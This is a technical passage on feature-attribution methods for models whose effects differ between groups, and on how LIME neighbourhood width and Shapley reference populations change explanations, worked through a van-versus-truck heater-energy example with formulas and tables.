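Even a known outcome may not reveal which group a vehicle belongs to. If the van's outcome is 2 and the noise variance is 0.25, the probability that it belongs to group B is 99.9%. With a noise variance of 4, the probability is only 29%, because a truck could easily have produced the same outcome and trucks are more common. When a vehicle's x1 equals its x2, the expected outcome is the same in both groups, so the observed outcome gives no information about membership.

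Repeated trips help identify a vehicle's group if the group stays the same. With a noise variance of 4 and known effect vectors, each additional trip by a van typically multiplies the odds that it belongs to group B by about 2.7. After 20 trips, its group is usually clear, and the company can explain the next prediction with the right effect vector.

A recorded switching feature can identify the group before the trip, but a standard mixture of regressions doesn't use it for this. *Model-based clustering via linear cluster-weighted models* (2012) credits Hennig (2000) with the criticism that such mixtures assume "assignment independence", meaning that the chance of belonging to each group is the same for all feature values. Papastamoulis and Perrakis (2024), in *Bayesian Cluster Weighted Gaussian Models*, describe two alternatives. A *mixture of experts* lets the group shares depend on the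 features. A *cluster-weighted model* also estimates how the features are distributed in each group, which changes the probability in step 1 to

p_ik ∝ π_k · N(y_i; a_k + β_k·x_i, σ_k²) · N(x_i; μ_k, S_k)

where μ_k and S_k are the group's feature means and covariance matrix. For a new case, the analyst leaves out the factor for the outcome. At x3 = 3, the remaining factors identify the van almost with certainty.

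Papastamoulis and Perrakis tested a Bayesian version on gene activity in 1,485 tumour samples from four types of cancer. The model predicted one gene's activity from that of 15 others and was not given the cancer types. It found four clusters, in which different genes affected the outcome. Three matched breast, kidney and thyroid cancer fairly well, but the lung cancer samples were mostly split between the fourth cluster (147 of 288) and the kidney cluster (125). The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.66. The model also used the distribution of the features, so this match does not show that differences in effects alone would have revealed the cancer types.

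Fitting was not always reliable. The sampling algorithm got stuck on inferior solutions in 12 of 30 runs. In separate simulations with four groups and only 250 cases, the method tended to find too many clusters. On the tumour data, the cluster-weighted model came second among the methods tested, predicting slightly less well than a random forest, but it gives the analyst explicit groups and coefficients.

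Recent mixtures of experts are designed to make both the assignment and the prediction readable. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) combines three types of classifier as experts, namely decision trees, linear support vector machines and quadratic discriminant analysis. A linear gate calculates each expert's probability from the features. The framework builds on a design by Brüggenjürgen and colleagues that used only shallow trees. With linear regressions as the experts, this structure can represent the running example exactly, because the log-odds of group B are 6·x3 − log 4, a linear function of x3. For the van at (2, 1, 3), the gate would show that x3 identifies the group, and the chosen expert would give the effect vector (0, 2, 0).

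## Choosing the neighbourhood for a local surrogate

An analyst can read the coefficients of a mixture of regressions directly, but needs an explanation method such as LIME for a neural network or a random forest. Even if such a model has learned both groups' effects correctly, LIME can attribute part of the trucks' effect to the van, because it fits the surrogate to the model's predictions over a whole neighbourhood, which may include trucks.

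### Sampling and weighting

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate g that minimises

Σ_z w(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for an artificial case z, w(z) is the weight of that case, and Ω(g) is a penalty on the complexity of the surrogate g. In the experiments, the penalty allowed at most K features. Lasso regression chose the features, and least squares then set their coefficients.

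Two settings control how local the result is: where the artificial cases lie, and how quickly their weights fall with distance. Suppose the artificial cases follow a normal distribution around the explained case, with a standard deviation of τ for each feature, and the weights are exp(−D²/(2ν²)). (The formula exp(−D²/σ²) given earlier is the same with ν = σ/√2.) The weighted cases then behave like an unweighted sample with a smaller standard deviation s, where

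1/s² = 1/τ² + 1/ν²

This s is the effective width. An analyst can reduce it through either setting, but reducing only ν wastes most of the artificial cases by giving them almost no weight.

### The van at different widths

Suppose the model predicts 2·x1 when x3 is negative and 2·x2 otherwise, which is almost exactly the best predictor for the running example. We explain the van at (2, 1, 3) with a linear surrogate on the raw features. In a normally distributed sample with independent features, the least-squares coefficient of a feature equals the model's average slope in that feature. The slope in x1 is 2 where x3 is negative and 0 elsewhere. Since x3 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of s in the sample, it is negative in a share Φ(−3/s) of the artificial cases, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Therefore

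coefficient on x1 = 2Φ(−3/s)

coefficient on x2 = 2 − 2Φ(−3/s)

The surrogate also has a coefficient for x3, because the output drops by 2 on average where x3 crosses zero. This coefficient is −2 times the density of the sample's x3 values at zero. The last column below shows how much of the variance in the model's outputs the surrogate reproduces over the sample.

| Effective width s | x1 | x2 | x3 | Local R² |
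|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 1.997 | −0.009 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 1.866 | −0.130 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.317 | 1.683 | −0.161 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.617 | 1.383 | −0.117 | 0.57 |

The explanation is accurate as long as the border at x3 = 0 is at least three effective widths away. At larger widths it gradually becomes less accurate, and an analyst can't detect this from the coefficients alone. At a width of 6, multiplying the coefficients by the van's feature values gives 1.23 for x1 and 1.38 for x2, so x2 still ranks first, but only narrowly. Above a width of about 7, x1 ranks first.

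As s grows, the coefficients approach (1, 1, 0) rather than the pooled model's (1.6, 0.4, 0), because half the cases in a very wide sample fall on each side of the border, whatever the actual shares of trucks and vans.

These figures assume that the sample is centred on the van. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe LIME as sampling around the mean of the data instead, and using only the weights to make the surrogate local. According to a formula from Garreau and von Luxburg, the weighted cases are then centred between the explained case and the data mean:

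centre = (ν² · data mean + τ² · case) / (ν² + τ²)

Where the sample is centred matters a lot for the van. Laugel and colleagues give the default width ν, for features scaled to a variance of 1, as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is about 1.3 here. If the sample is centred on the van, about 7% of the weight falls on the trucks' side, and the coefficients on x1 and x2 are 0.15 and 1.85. If it is centred on the data mean, where x3 is −1.8, the weighted average of x3 is almost exactly zero. Half of the weight then falls on the trucks' side, and both coefficients are about 1.

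### What binning does to the scores

For a linear model, the neighbourhood's width makes no difference if the surrogate uses the raw feature values. By default, LIME records only whether an artificial case falls in the same bin as the original, which makes the scores harder to predict.

For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that each binned score is proportional to the model's gradient, apart from sampling noise. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets a score near zero. Their formula amounts to

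score of feature j = a_j · (average of feature j inside the bin − average outside it)

where a_j is the model's coefficient and both averages use the weights. The two averages can coincide, and then an important feature gets a score of zero. In one example the model was 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight irrelevant features. At a width of 1, the scores were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although the two effects are equally strong. At a width of 0.53, the score of x2 disappeared. Changing the width had moved the centre of the weighted cases to the middle of the bin, so that the averages inside and outside it were equal.

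That analysis used weights based on straight-line distance. In the default software, the weight depends only on how many features fall into a different bin than the case being explained (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). For a linear model with these weights, the number of bins affects the scores but the width does not. In an example with evenly spread data and a centrally placed case, changing from four bins to five reduced all ten scores to nearly zero. For a non-linear model trained on wine data, the width did matter, and one feature's score changed sign as the width increased.

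The default settings wrongly rank x1 above x2 for the van, which the model predicts correctly from x2 alone. The top quarter of x3 values starts at −1.47, so this bin contains all the vans and a few trucks. LIME gives each artificial case an equal chance of being in any bin, which puts three quarters of the artificial cases in the lower bins, where all the vehicles are trucks. About 72% of the total weight is therefore on the trucks' side of zero. The van's x1 and x2 both lie in their top quarters, so the averages in the formula are the same for both, and x1 gets a score more than two and a half times as high as x2.

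Garreau and von Luxburg advise against small widths in this setting because the scores shrink to zero as the width does. The more likely cause is the software's ridge penalty, which is normally negligible but dominates when almost no weight is left outside the case's own bin. They present the shrinkage as a general property, which conflicts with their own result that the width has no effect for linear models. The large width they recommend would make the van's explanation slightly worse, with up to 77% of the weight on the trucks' side. Turning the binning off is a better solution when effects differ between groups.

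### Widths that are too small

Smaller neighbourhoods are always better in the table above only because the example model is perfectly linear on each side of the border. Real models have small irregularities, and a surrogate fitted to a very small neighbourhood picks them up.

If the irregularities act like independent noise with standard deviation e, the standard error of a surrogate's coefficient is about e/(s·√n) for n artificial cases and a neighbourhood of width s. With LIME's default of 5,000 cases and e = 0.1, the standard error is 0.0014 at a width of 1 but 1.4 at a width of 0.001. Since the true coefficients are 0 and 2, the second error is too large for the explanation to be useful.

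Taking more samples does not help if the irregularity is a fixed part of the model. An earlier example added a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000·x1) to the best predictor, which could change the gradient by 10. The slope of a surrogate with a width of 0.001 can still be off by 6. At a width of 0.005, the ripple averages out and the error is below 0.0001. A surrogate of moderate width can therefore describe a slightly rough model much better than the model's gradient does.

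Tree ensembles are piecewise constant, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a tree model approximates 2·x2 for vans with steps that are 0.5 wide and 1 high, and the van lies in the middle of a step. A surrogate with a width of 0.05 fits a flat surface and gives x2 a coefficient of zero. If the van lies 0.05 from the edge of a step, the coefficient is about 4.8. At a width of 0.5, the neighbourhood covers several steps and the coefficient is 2.00 in both positions.

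A narrow kernel also needs enough artificial cases close to the explained one. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a kernel width of 0.1 with 200 Gaussian samples per explanation. Whether this is enough depends on how far the samples spread. With three features and a standard deviation of 1, the 200 weights would sum to about 0.2 on average. LIME would have to estimate three coefficients and an intercept from the equivalent of a fifth of one nearby case, and an ordinary ridge penalty would push the coefficients close to zero.

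### Experiments with default and reduced widths

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on data much like the running example. A known decision tree used the first three of eight features to split the cases into six leaves. Inside each leaf, a linear rule with three active features determined the class. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each leaf, and recorded the three features it selected each time.

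LIME mostly selected the splitting features, and in several leaves it selected them in place of the features in the leaf's own rule. The default sampling used the standard deviation of the training data. This is about 0.29 for features spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the samples around any point extended over most of the other leaves. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for one leaf with a tenth of that spread. LIME then found the three correct features for the random forest. It also largely found them for the boosted trees, but one splitting feature still appeared.

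The splitting features are switching features. Their high scores describe the model correctly, as the score of x3 does near the border, but the scores don't show that these features matter only because they define borders.

The evidence for the smaller width comes from a single point in one leaf. The description of the data also seems incomplete. As published, the linear rules would put every case in the same class, because none of the features or stated coefficients are negative. The actual rule probably used centred features or a different threshold.

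Laugel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a classification task with two interlocking half-moons of points. They trained a random forest and plotted the decision boundaries of LIME's surrogates for three points. The forest's boundary ran in clearly different directions near the three points, but the surrogates' boundaries had similar slopes and resembled a single straight line through the whole dataset. The surrogates also agreed less well with the forest near the explained points than over larger areas.

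They then compared default LIME with two alternatives. One used a smaller kernel width, optimised for each dataset. The other, which they call Local Surrogate, searches outwards from the case for the nearest point that the model classifies differently, then samples evenly in a ball around it. The table shows how well each surrogate reproduced the model's classifications near the explained case, measured by AUC, which is 1 for perfect agreement in ranking and 0.5 for chance.

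| Dataset | Default LIME | LIME, smaller width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The smaller width barely helped on the four real datasets but made a large difference for Zhang and colleagues. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues moved the artificial cases closer to the explained point, while Laugel and colleagues changed only the weights and left the cases scattered over the whole dataset. An analyst who wants a more local explanation should therefore change the sampling first.

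Local Surrogate is not a good choice for the van because it is meant to describe a border between two classes, and heater energy has no classes. If we applied the same idea to the border at x3 = 0, half of the artificial vehicles would be on each side, and the coefficients on x1 and x2 would both be about 1.

### Neighbourhoods drawn from real cases

Artificial cases can also land in regions with little or no data. In the running example, a sample of width 3 around the van has 16% of its cases between x3 = −1 and x3 = 1, where only about 2% of real vehicles lie. As with ICE curves, the model has to extrapolate there, but the surrogate is fitted to these outputs like any others.

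Botari, Hvilshoj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, show that the choice of sampling distribution can change which feature ranks as most important. They generated points along a spiral and trained a neural network to predict the spiral's length up to each point from its two coordinates. The network's R² on test data was 0.999. At the point (0, 8), the spiral runs nearly horizontally, so the horizontal coordinate should matter most. LIME gave most of the importance to the vertical coordinate because many of its samples lay in the empty space between the spiral's arms. Sampling from an estimate of the data's distribution instead ranked the horizontal coordinate first, with the correct sign. This method still needs a radius that determines which training cases count as near.

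Other methods fit the surrogate to actual training cases, labelled with the model's predictions, and differ in how they choose those cases.

**DLIME** uses a cluster of training cases as the neighbourhood. In *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability*, Zafar and Khan (2021) start with every training case as its own cluster and repeatedly merge the most similar clusters, stopping when the next merge would join clusters much further apart than those already merged. They assign a new case to the cluster of its nearest neighbour and explain it with a linear regression fitted to the model's predictions for that cluster. Nothing in this procedure is random, so ten repetitions gave identical explanations, while the features selected by LIME varied.

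Zafar and Khan also measured the quality of explanations on twelve datasets, defining it as similarity to the coefficients of one logistic regression fitted to all the data. DLIME or a variant with trees as surrogates did at least as well as LIME on almost all of them, though LIME was significantly better on one synthetic dataset. However, when effects differ between groups, explanations score higher on this measure if they match the pooled effects. In the running example, an explanation of (1.6, 0.4, 0) for the van would get a perfect score, while the correct explanation, (0, 2, 0), would get a poor one.

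DLIME would probably work for the van, since trucks and vans are far apart in x3. But irrelevant features can determine its clusters, as with the k-means clusters discussed earlier, and small clusters leave few cases for the regression.

MAPLE uses a random forest to measure how similar cases are. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, train the forest on the predictions of the model they want to explain. In each tree, the training cases in the same leaf as the case being explained split a weight of 1 equally, and all other cases get zero. MAPLE averages these weights over the trees and uses them to fit a weighted linear regression. The neighbourhood is therefore narrow in directions where the model's output changes quickly and wide in those that don't affect it.

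This should suit the running example. A tree gains nothing by splitting on x3 first, since the average output is zero on both sides. But after splitting on x1, it can separate trucks with high predictions from vans with lower ones. Leaves near the van should then contain mostly vans, and the regression should return something close to (0, 2, 0).

The coefficient of zero for x3 would be correct within the group but would hide that x3 determines which effects apply. Plumb and colleagues propose plotting the feature's values among the most heavily weighted cases. If these values lie mostly to one side of the explained case's value, there is probably a border nearby. The van is in the middle of its group, so its plot would not show this imbalance. Repeating the plot while moving x3 through its range would reveal the border, because the neighbours would change abruptly from vans to trucks near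 x3 = 0. In tests, Plumb and colleagues saw such jumps at the steps of a step function, whereas the neighbours changed smoothly for a linear function.

Plumb and colleagues compared MAPLE with LIME on eight datasets by using each surrogate to predict a support vector model's outputs at random points around the explained case. When these points had a standard deviation of 0.1, MAPLE had lower errors on seven datasets, for example 0.15 against 0.28 for car fuel consumption. The difference on the eighth was not significant. When the standard deviation was 0.25, MAPLE was significantly better on four datasets, but LIME was significantly better on the three with the most features (70 to 103). They consider 0.25 too wide to count as local with so many features.

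*MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) looks for regions where the model behaves linearly by plotting its predictions against each feature separately and dividing the feature's range into sections with a roughly constant slope. The neighbourhood consists of the training cases that fall into the same section as the explained case for every feature. The user does not set a kernel width. The method does use a distance threshold to estimate the slopes, but Anwar and colleagues expect the explanations to be much less sensitive to that threshold than to a kernel width.

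MASALA was compared with LIME and CHILLI, a variant of LIME that bases its generated samples on the training data near the case. On data about the remaining life of aircraft engines, MASALA's average error was 35.9, compared with 60.5 for CHILLI and 67.0 for LIME at their best widths. On weather data from Heathrow airport, LIME with a width of 0.1 had an error of 0.00, compared with 0.50 for MASALA. But LIME's explanations at this width varied greatly between repetitions, with a consistency score of 0.54, where 1 means identical.

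The error in this comparison is the gap between the surrogate's prediction and the model's at the explained case alone. Plumb and colleagues point out that a surrogate with every slope set to zero can score perfectly on such a measure, because its constant can equal the model's prediction. LIME's error of 0.00 is therefore compatible with meaningless coefficients, and MASALA's lower error on the engine data does not prove that its coefficients are better.

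MASALA's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of features, because it treats each one separately. But this could also make it miss the switch in the running example. The average prediction is zero on both sides of x3 = 0, so a plot of predictions against x3 shows the same flat trend for trucks and vans. The method could separate the two groups only because of the distance between them and their different densities. Requiring a match on every feature may also leave very few training cases when there are many features.

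### Finding a usable width

There is no accepted rule for choosing the width. *Green LIME* (2025) says that the question is still under discussion and that a reasonable width is difficult, if not impossible, to specify when the shape of the model is unknown. Amoukou and Brunel consider the choice especially hard when there are many features. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists the width, the distance measure and the sampling strategy as settings that users have to tune. Some methods choose the width automatically. One is OptiLIME, which according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) looks for the best compromise between stable explanations and a close fit to the model.

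An analyst can also examine directly how the explanation depends on the width:

1. **Prepare the sample.** Turn off binning, scale the features to a variance of 1 and centre the artificial cases on the explained case.
2. **Sweep the width.** Fit the surrogate at widths from about 0.01 to 10, with equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Change the spread of the sample and not just the weights, and repeat each fit with several random samples.
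3. **Plot the coefficients against the width.** Look for a plateau, meaning a range of widths over which the coefficients stay nearly constant and the repetitions agree.
4. **Measure the local fit.** At each width, calculate the surrogate's R² on new artificial cases from the same neighbourhood.
5. **Report all of it.** Give the coefficients from the plateau together with the width and the local R².

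Ribeiro and colleagues recommended estimating how faithful an explanation is and showing the user the estimate. R² is a more informative measure of faithfulness than the absolute error, which becomes small in very narrow neighbourhoods because the model's output hardly varies there.

For the tree model with steps of 0.5, with the van in the middle of a step and the features left unscaled for simplicity, the sweep gives these results:

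| Effective width s | Coefficient on x2 | Local R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.97 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 0.86 |

The coefficient is stable for neighbourhood widths between about 0.25 and 1, and the fit is best near the upper end of that range. Surrogates fitted to narrower neighbourhoods describe single steps, and wider neighbourhoods include trucks.

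The coefficients also level off near (1, 1, 0) at very large widths. The local R² there is close to 0.5, so the analyst can tell this plateau from the useful one. But a good fit on a plateau shows only that the surrogate describes the model. For example, the surrogate for the pooled linear model has coefficients (1.6, 0.4, 0) and an R² of 1 at every width.

The sweep has to be repeated for each case because cases lie at different distances from the nearest border. Anwar and colleagues found that CHILLI's best width varied among 20 engine records. In the running example, a vehicle with x3 = 0.5 needs a width below about 0.17 to keep the other group's effect out of its explanation, but the tree model's steps require at least 0.25. No width satisfies both conditions, so the plot would show no plateau at the correct coefficients. For such a vehicle, it is more honest to report that it lies near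 a border and give the coefficients on each side than to pick a width and give a single list of scores.

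## Choosing the reference population for Shapley values

Shapley values depend on a reference population, the cases that supply values for features treated as unknown, rather than on a neighbourhood width. The calculation treats the switching feature as unknown part of the time, and if the population contains several groups, it then averages over every group's rule. Shapley values are therefore only partly local. For the van at (2, 1, 3), they rank x1 first even if the model correctly ignores x1 for vans.

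### The calculation for the van

The model again predicts 2·x1 when x3 is negative and 2·x2 otherwise. The reference population is the whole fleet, in which 80% of cases have a negative x3, and x1 and x2 average zero. There are eight sets of known features, each with its own expected prediction v(S):

| Known features | Expected prediction | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | both rules average zero |
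| x1 | 3.2 | 0.8·4 + 0.2·0 |
| x2 | 0.4 | 0.8·0 + 0.2·2 |
| x3 | 0 | the vans' rule applies, and x2 averages zero |
| x1, x2 | 3.6 | 0.8·4 + 0.2·2 |
| x1, x3 | 0 | the vans' rule applies, and x2 averages zero |
| x2, x3 | 2 | 2·1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 2·1 |

While x3 is unknown, learning that x1 is 2 raises the expected prediction by 3.2, because the model uses x1 for 80% of the fleet. Once x3 is known, x1 makes no difference. Since x1 comes before x3 in half of all orders, its score is half of 3.2, or 1.6. Learning x2 adds 0.4 while x3 is unknown and 2 once it is known, so the score of x2 is the average, 1.2. Learning x3 changes the expected prediction by 0 if it comes first, by −3.2 right after x1, by 1.6 right after x2 and by −1.6 if it comes last. These cases have weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the score of x3 is −0.8.

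The same steps for any van give

score of x1 = 0.8·x1

score of x2 = 1.2·x2

score of x3 = 0.8·(x2 − x1)

The scores for our van, 1.6, 1.2 and −0.8, correctly add up to the prediction of 2, but the largest belongs to x1, which the model does not use for this van. Replacing the pooled linear model with a correct one only halved the score of x1, from 3.2 to 1.6. Across all vans, x2 has the largest absolute score in only about 46% of cases, x3 in 35% and x1 in 19%.

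Explanations for trucks are much more accurate. A truck at (2, 1, −3) gets 3.6 for x1 and 0.2 each for x2 and x3, because only 20% of the reference population follows the vans' rule. The smaller a group is, the more its explanations reflect other groups' effects.

### A theorem for piecewise linear models

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this result. They assume that the features are independent and that the model divides the feature space into rectangular regions, each given by one interval per feature (which may be unbounded). Inside region k, the model is linear, with a coefficient a_lk for feature l. The Shapley value of feature l is then

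φ_l = Σ_k [ (I_lk / P_lk − 1) · Σ_S w(S)·v_k(S) + a_lk · (x_l − m_lk) · Σ_S w(S)·Q_k(S) ]

The sums over S run over all sets of other features, and w(S) is the usual Shapley weight. The other symbols are:

- I_lk is 1 if the case's value of feature l lies in region k's interval for that feature, and 0 otherwise.
- P_lk is the share of the population whose value lies in that interval, and m_lk is the average value among them.
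- v_k(S) is the part of the expected prediction that comes from region k when the features in S are known.
- Q_k(S) is the probability of being in region k when feature l and the features in S are known.

(The proof in the paper's appendix ends with an extra factor of P_lk in the last term. The formula here follows the main text, which is correct.)

The formula is much simpler for a feature that plays no part in the borders between regions. Its interval is then unlimited everywhere, so I_lk and P_lk are both 1 and the part with v_k(S) disappears. What remains is

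φ_l = (x_l − average of x_l) · Σ_k W_k·a_lk

where W_k is the probability of region k, averaged over the possible orders. The W_k add up to 1, so the score is the feature's distance from its average, multiplied by a weighted average of its coefficients in all the regions. For the van, the trucks' region has a weight of 0.4, because x3 is unknown half the time and 80% of the fleet is on the trucks' side. The vans' region has a weight of 0.6. The averaged coefficients are 0.8 for x1 and 1.2 for x2, in line with the scores above.

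So a feature with no effect in the case's own region will generally get a score if it has an effect somewhere else. Amoukou and Brunel add that this can happen even if the feature is "globally irrelevant", by which they mean only that it does not help define the regions. In that sense x1 is globally irrelevant in the running example, although it determines the outcome for four out of five vehicles. If a feature has a zero coefficient in every region and does not affect the borders, the formula gives it a score of zero. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that this holds for any model and any reference population, provided that unknown features are drawn independently of the known ones.

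Amoukou and Brunel say that the problem extends to neural networks with piecewise linear activations. This is very plausible, but the theorem does not cover most such networks, because the borders between their linear regions are usually slanted.

They also question averaging over all sets of known features, because some sets predict poorly. In the table above, learning x2 after x1 moves the expectation from 3.2 to 3.6, further from the actual prediction of 2. They propose R-LOCO, which computes importance separately for each region.

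### Why this output rather than the average?

Shapley values can be defended as correct answers to a different question, namely why the model gave this output rather than its average output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), which criticizes the method, describes the question this way. The average covers the whole fleet, so the trucks' rule is relevant to the answer. Someone who knows only that a vehicle is out in the cold should expect high heater use, because most vehicles in the fleet respond to cold. Learning that the vehicle is a van should lower that expectation. The scores of 1.6 for x1 and −0.8 for x3 accurately describe this sequence.

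These scores do not show what would happen if the weather changed. If x1 fell from 2 to 1, its score would fall by 0.8, the score of x3 would rise by 0.8, and the prediction would stay at 2.

Merrick and Taly make the comparison explicit. They prove that a Shapley value for a reference population is the average of the Shapley values computed against each reference case on its own. Compared with trucks, the van's average scores are (2, 1, −1). Compared with other vans, they are (0, 2, 0). The scores for the whole fleet are a mixture of the two:

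0.8·(2, 1, −1) + 0.2·(0, 2, 0) = (1.6, 1.2, −0.8)

Each choice of reference answers its own question:

| Why does the prediction differ from that of... | x1 | x2 | x3 | Base value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the average vehicle? | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| the average van? | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the average truck? | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| a truck with the same x1 and x2? | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |

Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the question first and then a reference population that fits it. In one of their examples, a model rejected a loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed about 0.00. Compared only with accepted applications, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons. An applicant who wants to know how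 they differ from successful applicants needs the comparison with accepted applications. Similarly, *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only harmless network traffic as its reference population, so the scores show how a suspicious record differs from normal ones.

Comparing vans only with vans agrees with the effect vector, but it hides the effect of being a van. Suppose again that vans use 5 more units of heater energy than trucks on every trip. The prediction for our van rises to 7. With the whole fleet as the reference, the base value is 1 and the score of x3 rises from −0.8 to 3.2, which shows that being a van matters a lot. With only vans as the reference, the scores are still (0, 2, 0), and the 5 units appear only in the base value. Similarly, if a lending model adds 5 points of risk for everyone in one district, a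 within-district reference would give the district a score of zero, so an auditor looking for unequal treatment should not rely on that reference.

Whether the defence succeeds depends on how readers interpret the scores. Kumar and colleagues point out that the average output may not correspond to any realistic case, and that an average over many different comparisons may not summarise them sensibly. In the running example, no single vehicle that would be a natural comparison gives the scores (1.6, 1.2, −0.8). A fleet manager who sees x1 at the top of the list will probably conclude, wrongly, that the cold is causing this van's heater use.

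### Reference populations near the case

If the groups are unknown, one option is to give more weight to reference cases that resemble the explained case. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) call this Neighbourhood SHAP in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. They weight each reference case by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the explained case in the unknown features. In their motivating example, ordinary SHAP gives a switching feature an equally large score however far the case is from the border. The same is true of x3 in the running example.

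With σ = 2, the van's scores are about 0.01 for x1, 1.33 for x2 and −0.01 for x3. The ranking is now correct, but the score of x2 has shrunk from 2 to 1.33 because the weighted reference cases have an average x2 of 0.33 instead of zero. With σ = 4, trucks get enough weight to raise the score of x1 to 0.62.

As σ approaches zero, so do all the scores, because the case is then compared only with near-copies of itself. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) reports a related result, that a reference distribution centred on the explained case gave non-zero scores only for functions that were strongly non-linear or even (symmetric about zero). Shrinking the reference neighbourhood therefore makes the contributions disappear, whereas shrinking LIME's neighbourhood leaves its slope for x2 at 2.

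Local references can also change a score's sign. When Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a prediction of bike rentals on a very warm day, temperature had a positive score with the full reference population but a negative one with a small neighbourhood. The correlations between temperature and rentals had the same signs, at 0.47 overall and −0.08 among days of similar temperature. But −0.08 is close to zero, so it is weak evidence that more heat reduces rentals. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the scores over a range of neighbourhood widths, which requires no additional runs of the model because only the weights on the reference points change. The scores shrink as the neighbourhood narrows, so it makes sense to compare their relative sizes.

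*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) instead clusters the training data with k-means on a reduced set of features and compares each case with its own cluster. If the chosen features include x3, the van's scores would be (0, 2, 0). If the clusters separated short trips from long ones, as in the earlier example, both clusters would still contain 80% trucks and the scores would not change.

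One can also cluster the explanations themselves. Merrick and Taly compute scores against each reference case separately and run k-means on the results. In the running example, every comparison with another van gives x1 and x3 a score of zero, while comparisons with trucks almost never do, so a plot of the individual scores would show the two groups. Such a plot can also show effects that cancel out in the average. In Merrick and Taly's bike-rental model, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals for one prediction, but it had the largest score in over 60% of the comparisons.

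### Summaries and small samples of the reference population

To save computing time, analysts often replace the reference population with a few summary rows or a small random sample. Summary rows can change the scores. In the running example, a single row of feature averages has x3 = −1.8, which is on the trucks' side. With that row as the reference, the van's scores are (2, 1, −1), as if the fleet contained no vans. Two k-means centres, weighted by cluster size, would restore the scores for the whole fleet.

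Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the effect of such choices using 100 reference rows, a number common in official SHAP tutorials. On a credit dataset, they compared the resulting explanations of a decision tree with those from the full training data. The top three features differed by more than their benchmark for disagreement in 89% of comparisons when the rows came from a k-means summary, but in only 6% when they were sampled at random. The summaries were still more consistent between runs. Hwang and colleagues note that a summary defines a different reference population, so its scores are not simply worse estimates of the same quantity.

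Shapley values can change with the random sample used as the reference population. For a neural network on the same dataset, two runs with different samples disagreed about the most important feature 43% of the time, although randomness elsewhere in the algorithm may have contributed. A random sample can also miss small groups entirely. If only 1% of trips came from vans, a random sample of 100 trips would contain no vans more than a third of the time. Sampling a fixed number of trips from each known group and weighting the groups by their true shares avoids this.

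### Marginal and conditional values

The calculation so far uses the interventional version described earlier, which many papers call *marginal*. The observational, or *conditional*, version draws values for the unknown features only from cases that match on the known features. Both versions give the same result in the running example, but they would differ if the groups also differed in x1 or x2.

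Suppose that x2 averages 2 in vans and −2 in trucks, with everything else unchanged. Our van, with an x2 of 1, now has fewer door openings than a typical van but many more than a typical truck. The scores become:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Base value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, whole fleet | 1.6 | 2.0 | −2.4 | 0.8 |
| Conditional, whole fleet | 1.1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Vans only, either version | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

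The marginal and conditional scores for the whole fleet have opposite signs for both x2 and x3. When x3 is known and x2 is not, the marginal version combines a van's x3 with door openings that mostly come from trucks. This gives an expected prediction of −2.4, against which the van's actual x2 looks high. The conditional version takes into account that a vehicle with this x3 is a van, so the expected prediction is 4 and the same x2 looks low. It also gives x1 a smaller score, because it uses the fact that a vehicle with this x2 has a 93% probability of being a van. However, conditioning does not completely remove the trucks' effect on the scores.

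Among vans alone, the features are independent and the two versions agree. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that searches for regions where explanations agree in this way.

The conditional scores also depend on how many features identify the group. Suppose the original example included an exact copy of x3, such as wheelbase alongside weight. The model's predictions would not change, but x1 would come before both copies in only a third of the orders, so its conditional score would fall from 1.6 to 1.07. With nine such features, it would be 0.32. If the model uses only one of the copies, the marginal score stays at 1.6. Kumar and colleagues criticise this dependence on redundant features because two audits of effectively the same model could produce different results.

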